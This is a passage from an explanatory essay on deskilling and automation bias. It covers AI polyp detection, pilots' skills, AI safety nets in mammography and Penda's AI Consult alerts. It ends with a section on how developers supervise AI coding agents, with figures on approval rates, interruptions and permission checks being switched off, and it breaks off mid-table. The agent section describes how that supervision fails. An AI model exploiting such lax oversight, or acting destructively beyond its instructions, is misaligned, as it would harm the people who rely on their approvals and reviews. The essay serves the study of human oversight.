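Researchers have studied the benefits of AI during the procedure much more. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of trials with more than 30,000 people, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. The share of adenomas that doctors missed fell from 35.3% to 16.1%. Detection of advanced growths rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%, and another large analysis found no significant improvement for advanced adenomas.

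AI has also helped doctors find adenomas in everyday practice. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) compared US veterans' hospitals that received AI detection software with others that didn't. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies and that detection rose among doctors of every skill level.

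Other trials have found little benefit where doctors were already good. ReachMD reports that in the German trial, ten doctors who had each done more than 10,000 colonoscopies found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with AI and 32.9% without. That difference could easily be due to chance. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* also found no significant overall gain in detection, though junior doctors benefited. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports no improvement in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer.

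Suppose AI adds 8 percentage points to the detection rate when it is on, as in the meta-analysis, and regular use takes away 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. A hospital's overall detection rate then rises if the hospital uses AI in more than about 43% of its colonoscopies. If the hospital always has AI on, the loss of unaided skill doesn't affect the detection rate.

That calculation may overstate the software's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate the gain. If the whole 6-point loss were counted as gain in those trials, the real gain over doctors who had never used AI would be only 2 points, and the hospital would have to use AI more than 75% of the time to see a net benefit. This can't explain the gain in Norway, however, where the less experienced doctors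 improved by 7.6 points over their own results from before they had used the software.

Detection rates also count a tiny adenoma the same as a dangerous one. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI. The letter suggests that the AI's boxes may draw attention away from serious growths and toward trivial ones. But the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high without AI, and cancers are usually easier to spot than small polyps, so the two groups may have differed in ways the matching missed.

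### Which skills pilots keep

Pilots who supervise an autopilot give up more of the task than doctors who use polyp detection. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how this had affected the skills of 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. They also had to navigate without the flight computer and recognise instrument failures after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings.

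The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, although only two of the 16 ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. None of them practised navigating without the computer, and when they had to, they strayed from their assigned altitude on 5 of 32 occasions, by an average of almost 4,700 feet.

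An earlier experiment, described by Casner and colleagues, found the same pattern in people who had stopped flying altogether. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly.

About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew with the least automation. Pilots whose minds wandered more while using automation tended to do worse on the mental tasks. This suggests that supervising can preserve some skill if the pilot keeps working out what the aircraft should do next. Another possible explanation is that less able pilots are more easily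 distracted.

Manual control can still suffer. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, gave 126 randomly selected airline pilots a manual approach to fly in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who land far more often, did better than long-haul pilots. An earlier study, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, gives a sense of the size of the gap:

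| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed outside licensing limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

Casner's results conflict with these less than they seem to. He counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues used a stricter limit and also measured smaller errors. Pilots may keep enough skill to land safely but fly less precisely.

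### Why the cause is hard to prove

The captains in Haslbeck's study were also 20 years older than the first officers, had left flight school 20 years earlier, and flew a different, much heavier aircraft. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap. de Winter and colleagues point out that proving deskilling would take a long experiment in which some people agreed to give up automation while others kept using it. Few airlines or hospitals would accept that, and doctors working without AI may miss polyps.

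It is also difficult to separate forgetting from never having learned. A pilot who struggles without a flight computer may have lost the skill or may never have practised it much. Even a skill that has been lost can return quickly. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment in which people learned to keep a model aeroplane level, then went one or two years without practice. They were worse when they started again but recovered in about 15 minutes. A delay of that length would be fine for a doctor starting an unassisted shift, but a pilot whose autopilot has just failed may not have 15 minutes.

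The Polish doctors averaged only 42 unassisted colonoscopies each before AI and 34 after, too few to distinguish a decline in any one doctor's skill from chance. A study would need about 820 colonoscopies before and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. A better study would randomly choose which hospitals get AI first and measure unassisted detection at all of them over the same months. The changes in Polish screening would then have affected hospitals with and without AI alike.

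### Who does the looking

A doctor using AI polyp detection is always busy steering the camera, but steering doesn't exercise the skill of spotting polyps. If doctors wait for the software to draw a box around a suspected polyp, the software is doing the visual search, even though the doctors are still officially in charge of the search.

Budzyń and colleagues cite some direct evidence that this happens. An eye-tracking study by Troya and others found that doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. In an experiment with mammograms, doctors detected less when they expected the software to help. Both experiments suggest that people search less when they expect a machine to search for them, though neither shows a lasting loss of skill.

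The pilots' results fit this explanation. Their skills declined most in the mental work that the flight computer had taken over, and the decline seemed greater among those who stopped following along in their heads. Keeping a skill therefore probably depends more on still doing the perceptual or mental step oneself than on whether one is acting or supervising. The kind of skill also matters, since the pilots' manual control held up better than their navigation after years with little practice.

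This could also explain why the same software might weaken one doctor's skill and not another's. A doctor who searches each stretch of colon and treats the box as a second opinion gets as much practice as before. Nobody has tested this directly, because the studies so far have compared periods and groups of doctors without measuring how each doctor used the software.

### Can people keep their skills?

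Some skills may not be worth keeping. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later they no longer need to, because they can fix many of those complications without open surgery.

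The argument is weaker for colonoscopy. The software can mark only what the camera shows, and it misses some polyps that are in view. A doctor who has stopped searching can't make up for those misses, so unaided skill still matters when the AI is on.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends having doctors regularly work without AI and keeping separate records of how well they do with and without it. But the Polish centres were already doing nearly half their colonoscopies without AI when the detection rate fell. If the drop was real, this unassisted work was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese hospital also had some rooms with AI and some without, and saw no drop.

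Working without AI may do little to maintain doctors' skill if they never find out what they missed. A hospital could record unassisted colonoscopies, run the software on the video afterwards and show the doctor any polyps that only the software found. The drawback is that the patient might need another colonoscopy if a missed polyp was clinically important.

The practice also has to cover the right skill. The FAA encourages airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions permit. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots sometimes switched off the autopilot, but they left on the flight director, which shows the pilot how to move the controls, so they were practising carrying out the computer's decisions rather than making their own.

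The software could also wait a second or two before drawing a box, which would give the doctor time to find the polyp first. The delay would have to be short, because the camera keeps moving and the polyp may go out of view. None of the colonoscopy trials described here tested this, so it is unclear whether a delay would preserve skill or how many polyps it would cause doctors to miss.

Software can also help doctors search without telling them where the polyps are. GastroAGI's *EYE-SIGHT Trial*, the company's account of a randomised trial, reports that feedback encouraging doctors to look towards the edges of the screen improved detection without lengthening the examination. This is a promising design for a guardian because the doctor still has to recognise the polyp. The next step is to test whether doctors who train with the feedback search better once it is turned off.

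Hospitals and airlines need to test their staff without the machine, whatever else they try, because people are poor judges of their own skill. The Flight Safety Foundation reports a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but they performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate on every manoeuvre.

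An individual doctor might need years to do 820 unassisted colonoscopies, so detection rates are too slow a test of one doctor's skill. Feinberg School of Medicine's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes software that assesses a colonoscopy from its video, which could give doctors feedback much sooner. Hospitals could also test doctors on recorded videos with known polyps. Doctors found an adenoma in only about a quarter of the Polish colonoscopies, but every clip in a test could contain a polyp or a harmless fold that looks like one. The test would measure how well doctors search for polyps by eye, which is the skill detection software is most likely to replace, but not how well they steer the camera.

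## AI that checks doctors' decisions

Unlike polyp-detection software, a checker can wait for the doctor's decision and raise an alert only when its own assessment differs. Two large deployments worked this way, one in German breast screening and one in Nairobi clinics. Researchers counted the alerts and how often clinicians acted on them, so these studies come much closer than the colonoscopy trials to measuring a guardian's catch rate.

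### Two roles in German breast screening

In Germany's screening programme for women aged 50 to 69, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests. Only about six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so nearly all the images show nothing wrong.

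*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one of the two radiologists used software from the German company Vara for 260,739 of the women, and neither used it for the other 201,079. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

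The software labelled the least suspicious scans, about 57% of the total, "normal" in the list of scans waiting to be read. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, the radiologist first read the scan unaided. If the radiologist judged it normal, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

| Per 1,000 women, after adjustment | With AI | Without AI |
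|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Radiologists using the software found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) without recalling more women. But about six in ten of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Some of the women diagnosed with it may have had treatment they didn't need. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

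### What the safety net caught

| Scans in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| All scans | 260,739 |
| Software rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist passed it, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The clinic recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The safety net also led to the recall of 337 women who turned out not to have cancer. These recalls meant anxiety and extra tests, but for only 1.3 women per 1,000 screened.

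Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. This may be a slight overstatement, because a second radiologist also read each scan and might have found some of them. But 204 cancers is 0.78 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted gain of one per 1,000, so the software probably did catch an error in most of these cases.

The number of errors it missed is harder to establish. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those alerts were for women who had cancer. The researchers plan to find out using two to three years of follow-up.

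The software also labeled some scans with cancer "normal." Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans with that label. In the comparison group, they found 25 among 107,164 scans that the software had put in the same category, almost twice the rate. The label may have made radiologists less careful, but they sent about 5% of these scans to a consensus conference in both groups, so they don't seem to have dismissed them more readily. With so few cancers, the gap could also be due to chance.

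Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans labelled normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read, and the clinics would have recalled 15% fewer women and found 16.7% more cancers than in the comparison group. Having radiologists read these scans added very little overall, although it mattered a great deal to the 20 women whose cancers would otherwise have been missed. It also led the clinics to recall 1,885 women needlessly.

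### When radiologists choose which scans to read with AI

Radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use Vara's viewer, and they could see the "normal" label before deciding. Some used the viewer to go quickly through the scans labelled normal, which had their own tab, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer couldn't enlarge all four of a woman's images at once for part of the study, and because consensus conferences were easier when everyone had used the same program.

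This makes a direct comparison of scans read with and without the AI misleading. In an invented example, suppose the AI has no effect. It labels 6,000 of 10,000 scans normal, and radiologists find cancer in 0.2 per 1,000 of those and in 15 per 1,000 of the others. If they use the AI viewer for 70% of the scans labeled normal but only half of the others, they will find about 5 cancers per 1,000 scans with the AI and 8 without it. The AI would appear to lower the detection rate, and the same bias could hide the benefit of an AI that helped.

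Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to deal with this. They adjusted for the software's label and for which radiologists had read the scan, and gave the most weight to scans that could easily have ended up in either group. Before adjustment, clinics recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. After adjustment, the AI group had a slightly lower recall rate.

Several other adjustment methods gave similar results, as did a test that looked for an effect where there should have been none. But researchers can't adjust for a reason they didn't record, such as a radiologist's hunch after a first glance at the images. Alexander Katalinic, one of the investigators, said on Vara's website that an observational study was feasible and could include more women quickly. That is a fair defence, but a randomised trial would have avoided the problem.

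In Sweden's MASAI trial of 105,915 women, AI helped decide whether one radiologist or two should read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared how many cancers were found after a clear result from screening with and without AI. According to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), there were 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which showed that AI was no worse. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI.

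The Swedish figure allows a rough estimate of the share of missed cancers that the German safety net catches. If two German radiologists also find about 74% of cancers, then without AI they found 5.7 per 1,000 and missed about 2. The safety net found 0.78 per 1,000, or roughly 40% of the missed cancers. This estimate combines data from two countries and assumes that the radiologists would have missed all 204 cancers, so the true figure could easily be 30% or 50%. That is still well below what one might expect from software that often matches radiologists in tests, because the cancers radiologists miss are hard to see and radiologists reject half the alerts.

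### When the AI's opinion comes first

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists are affected by seeing a suggestion before they decide. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan appeared beside a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

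| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, still got more than half of these scans wrong. Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans with nine readers. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), the share of scans rated as clear fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among the most experienced.

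*Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the Dratsch figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and wrong 30% of the time on the main set. A real product should be wrong less often, so it would mislead radiologists less often. But they might also trust it more and be less likely to notice its errors.

An AI system can also mislead the people who use it by failing to flag a problem. *Automation bias in action*, a study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues published in *Radiology* in July 2026, tracked the eye movements of ten British mammogram readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed the scans alone, then six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. For 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence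 reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at these scans slightly less intently with the AI.

False marks did not cause the same harm. On 14 healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without. They could examine a mark and dismiss it, but when the AI missed a cancer, they had no mark to examine. They seem to have taken the lack of a mark as reassurance, which is a form of automation bias.

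These results show that radiologists judge less independently when they see the AI's marks first. Suppose an AI misses 20 of every 100 cancers, and the radiologist accepts all the ones it finds. A radiologist who judges the scans before seeing the marks would detect 71% of the AI's misses, leaving about 6 cancers undetected. One who sees the marks first would detect only 39%, leaving about 12. Showing the marks first would therefore double the number of cancers the pair misses, even with the same software and an equally skilled radiologist. The study was a small pilot, and two-thirds of its scans contained cancer, so the size of the effect in ordinary screening is uncertain.

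The AI's marks can still help radiologists on average. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested radiologists on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and found that they were more accurate with AI. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the radiologists spent more time on the areas the AI had marked and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the marks are right, but it could also lead a radiologist to miss a cancer the AI didn't mark.

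### Asking the doctor first

An obvious remedy is to have doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight gave a provisional answer before seeing the results and could then revise it.

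| | AI shown from the start | Provisional answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding when the AI flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so the researchers could compare cases just above and below that threshold, where the evidence was nearly the same. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered before seeing them reported 25% and 40%. The flag therefore seems to have influenced both groups, but it had more effect on those who saw it from the start.

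Answering first protected the radiologists from some of the AI's errors, but they also made less use of its correct answers. When their provisional answer differed from the AI's, they changed it only about 5% of the time, although the AI was more accurate than they were (94%). Overall accuracy was therefore about the same whether or not they answered first. Answering first didn't noticeably lengthen the task, but the radiologists who did so found the AI less useful.

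The German radiologists also judged first, yet they accepted 48% of the safety net's alerts. The comparison is loose because the software, tasks and patients all differed. But the German alerts were rare, pointed to a particular area and required a response, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to look through flags on many findings and could move on without responding. Accepting an alert also committed the German radiologists to less, because colleagues would discuss the case before recalling anyone. A second opinion is probably easier to accept when it means taking another look rather than admitting an error.

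Doctors who change their minds after seeing an AI's assessment haven't necessarily re-examined the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then saw the AI's assessment. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. A doctor who becomes more confident for that reason has no new evidence from the image.

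A clinic can also keep the AI's reading separate. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) had software analyse each mammogram in addition to the usual two radiologists. No reader influences another, but someone still has to decide what to do when the readings differ.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Primary care clinicians deal with a wider range of problems than mammogram readers, and may see a feverish baby and then an adult with chest pain. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to check their notes during visits.

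Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. An earlier version gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version runs whenever they finish an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. It returns one of three colours:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
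- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious safety concern and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can acknowledge a red alert and change nothing. AI Consult is therefore a guardian that can interrupt but can't overrule.

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Penda instead runs the check after the clinician makes a decision but before he or she commits to it in front of the patient. The advice usually arrives within three seconds.

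Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025, and treated the first month as a settling-in period. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, then rated the records of 5,666 visits.

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | First month | Main period |
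|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

In the main period, there was about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits with the tool. But errors remained common. The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

The raters saw only what the clinicians had written. AI Consult led clinicians to write longer notes, about 600 characters instead of 490 by the end, so some of the improvement may have been in the records rather than the care. Two doctors rating the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, and OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it. The result is still useful evidence, especially as the clinicians were randomly assigned and the raters didn't know who had the tool,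 but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

Penda measured uptake by the share of visits that ended with a red alert still in place, which it called "left in red". The software also checked the comparison group's records without showing those clinicians the results, so Penda could calculate the same figure for both groups. At first, the share was 35 to 40% in both. Clinicians with AI Consult were ignoring or missing so many alerts that the tool made little difference.

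Penda then began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool, managers coached individuals, and clinicians learned how their left-in-red rates compared with everyone else's. Engineers had also made the alerts faster and more reliable. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Because these changes overlapped and everyone was gaining experience, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the coaching.

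The share of visits with an initial red alert also fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it hardly changed in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning, which would be the opposite of the deskilling reported among doctors performing colonoscopies in Poland. They may well have been learning, but they could also have learned to write notes that avoid alerts. Distinguishing the two would require testing clinicians without the tool.

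The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. The extra time would be noticeable in a clinic with a full waiting room.

In the most serious case where alerts weren't acted on, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen later died. AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. This happened early in the first month, when alerts didn't always display properly, and Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the software had produced red alerts that it was set not to show. Reviewers thought both deaths were potentially preventable. They found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but they examined only 12 safety reports, and staff may not report every problem.

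Only about four in ten patients answered a follow-up call, and those who answered did about equally well in both groups. After eight days, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The randomised trial

A later trial tested whether patients benefited from AI Consult (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

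The trial found no clear benefit from AI. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or being harmed by a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

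The study was also too small to rule out an effect. The researchers had planned to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was a lot to expect from software that had reduced treatment errors by 13% in the earlier study. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, and many errors in the notes probably make no difference within two weeks. Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

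The clinicians' decisions did seem to improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with AI Consult. Consultations were hardly longer this time, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinical officer, Njeri, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her to recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Such cases matter a great deal to the families but are too rare to have much effect on the trial's average.

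The trial also shows how much potential benefit the clinicians left unused. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts:

| | Share of red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician didn't follow it | 23.2% |

The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. The software was good at flagging errors, but clinicians often failed to correct them. Unlike the earlier deployment, this trial gave clinicians no incentives to follow alerts.

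Penda would do better to ask clinicians for a brief reason whenever they reject a red alert than to make them follow every one. On these figures, full compliance would mean acting on about 22 good alerts for every bad one, but some of the bad advice could do serious harm, and the clinician can examine the patient while the software has only the notes. Ranking clinicians by how many alerts they clear also gives them a reason to clear alerts they should be questioning. Asking for a reason would make ignoring an alert slightly harder without removing the clinician's judgement, and Penda would learn from the answers where the software was wrong.

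### Where to set the threshold

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts when too many are unimportant. It is especially hard to avoid when errors are rare. Suppose radiologists have cleared 1,000 women, two of whom have cancer. A checker that catches half the missed cancers and wrongly flags 5.7% of healthy women would raise one correct alert and 57 false ones.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI found more cancers than the first human reader but wrongly flagged 5.7% of women without cancer, compared with the reader's 4.8%. That rate may be fine when other readers go on to review the case, but a radiologist who had already passed the scan would soon tire of the interruptions. Vara set the threshold for its safety net much higher, so it produced only about ten false alerts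 for every cancer found, but it also gave no alert for many less obvious cases.

Vara used a second model, tuned to miss as few cancers as possible, for the "normal" label. About 40% of scans fell between the thresholds for an alert and a "normal" label, and the software gave them neither. This sensibly avoids forcing every uncertain case into an alert or an all-clear, but it works only if radiologists don't treat the lack of an alert as reassurance.

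Penda set its threshold mainly by giving the language model written instructions and examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, always had to trigger a red alert. At first, many gaps in the patient's history also had to trigger one. Those alerts were often reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the rule. It also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one alert could set off another. Penda added the green tick because, without it, clinicians waited to see whether an alert was coming.

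The green tick can also mislead clinicians. The raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red and 34% of those that ended in green. The colours were therefore informative, but a clinician who took green to mean that the treatment was right would be wrong about a third of the time, at least by the raters' standards. A neutral message such as "check complete" would tell clinicians that they could stop waiting without suggesting that everything was fine.

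A threshold that works in one place may also fail in another. When researchers ran Google's system on live cases at 12 British sites, its scores differed enough from those in the earlier data that they had to recalibrate the threshold. A clinic that installs a checker therefore needs to keep measuring how often it raises alerts, how often staff accept them, and what it misses. To find what it missed, the clinic has to follow up with patients later.

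## AI coding agents and the people who supervise them

A programmer can choose between the two arrangements from one task to the next. If the programmer writes the code and an AI system reviews it, the AI is a guardian. If a *coding agent* writes the code, the programmer becomes the supervisor. A coding agent is a program that plans work, edits files, runs commands and tests the result, mostly by itself. Two of the best known are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex.

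Supervision ought to work better with coding agents than in a car, because many software mistakes are easy to undo and an agent can wait while its supervisor thinks. But agents write code faster than anyone can read it, sometimes with tools the supervisor has never used.

### Where a person can step in

| When | What the person does | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Sets limits, such as files the agent may not delete | Anything nobody thought to forbid |
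| At the planning stage | Reads and corrects the agent's plan | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Before an action | Approves or refuses a command | One harmful command among many harmless ones |
| During the run | Watches the log and stops the agent if necessary | Errors that scroll past too quickly |
| After the run | Reads and tests the code | Damage already done, and bugs the tests don't cover |

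For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put most of their effort into planning and final review. They rarely watched an agent work, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. When they spotted a mistake halfway through, their attempts to correct the agent often failed. One developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

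Approval at one stage can't replace approval at another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in a single command. Suppose the plan is to delete an old test database, but the agent types the name of the live one. Approving the plan doesn't prevent the mistake, and the final review happens after the data are gone. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's output misses too many errors, so people must also supervise the run itself, which the developers mostly didn't do.

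The developers' final reviews relied on shortcuts too. They took the plan as a fair account of what the agent had done, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed. They also tended to trust the agent when the technology was new to them. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. Dhanorkar and her colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to an impossible amount of reading, which is fair for a prototype. But when developers trust the agent with unfamiliar technology, they check its work less even though they are also less likely to notice a mistake by chance.

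### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user stops it.)

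Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise their agents, but step in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

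The agent also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. The most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches (35%). These questions let a person help when the agent is unsure, much as Waymo's cars send questions to remote staff, but they don't help with errors the agent hasn't detected.

People are less involved when agents do more complex tasks. Among agents that outside companies had built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude Code's longest turns are also getting longer. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

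Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that users approved 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. About half of the users active on the command-line version had also written a rule that let some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

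### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading. They may well do so, but the same figure could come from very different combinations of agent and user:

| Invented example | Requests that are harmful | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | All requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good agent, attentive user | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
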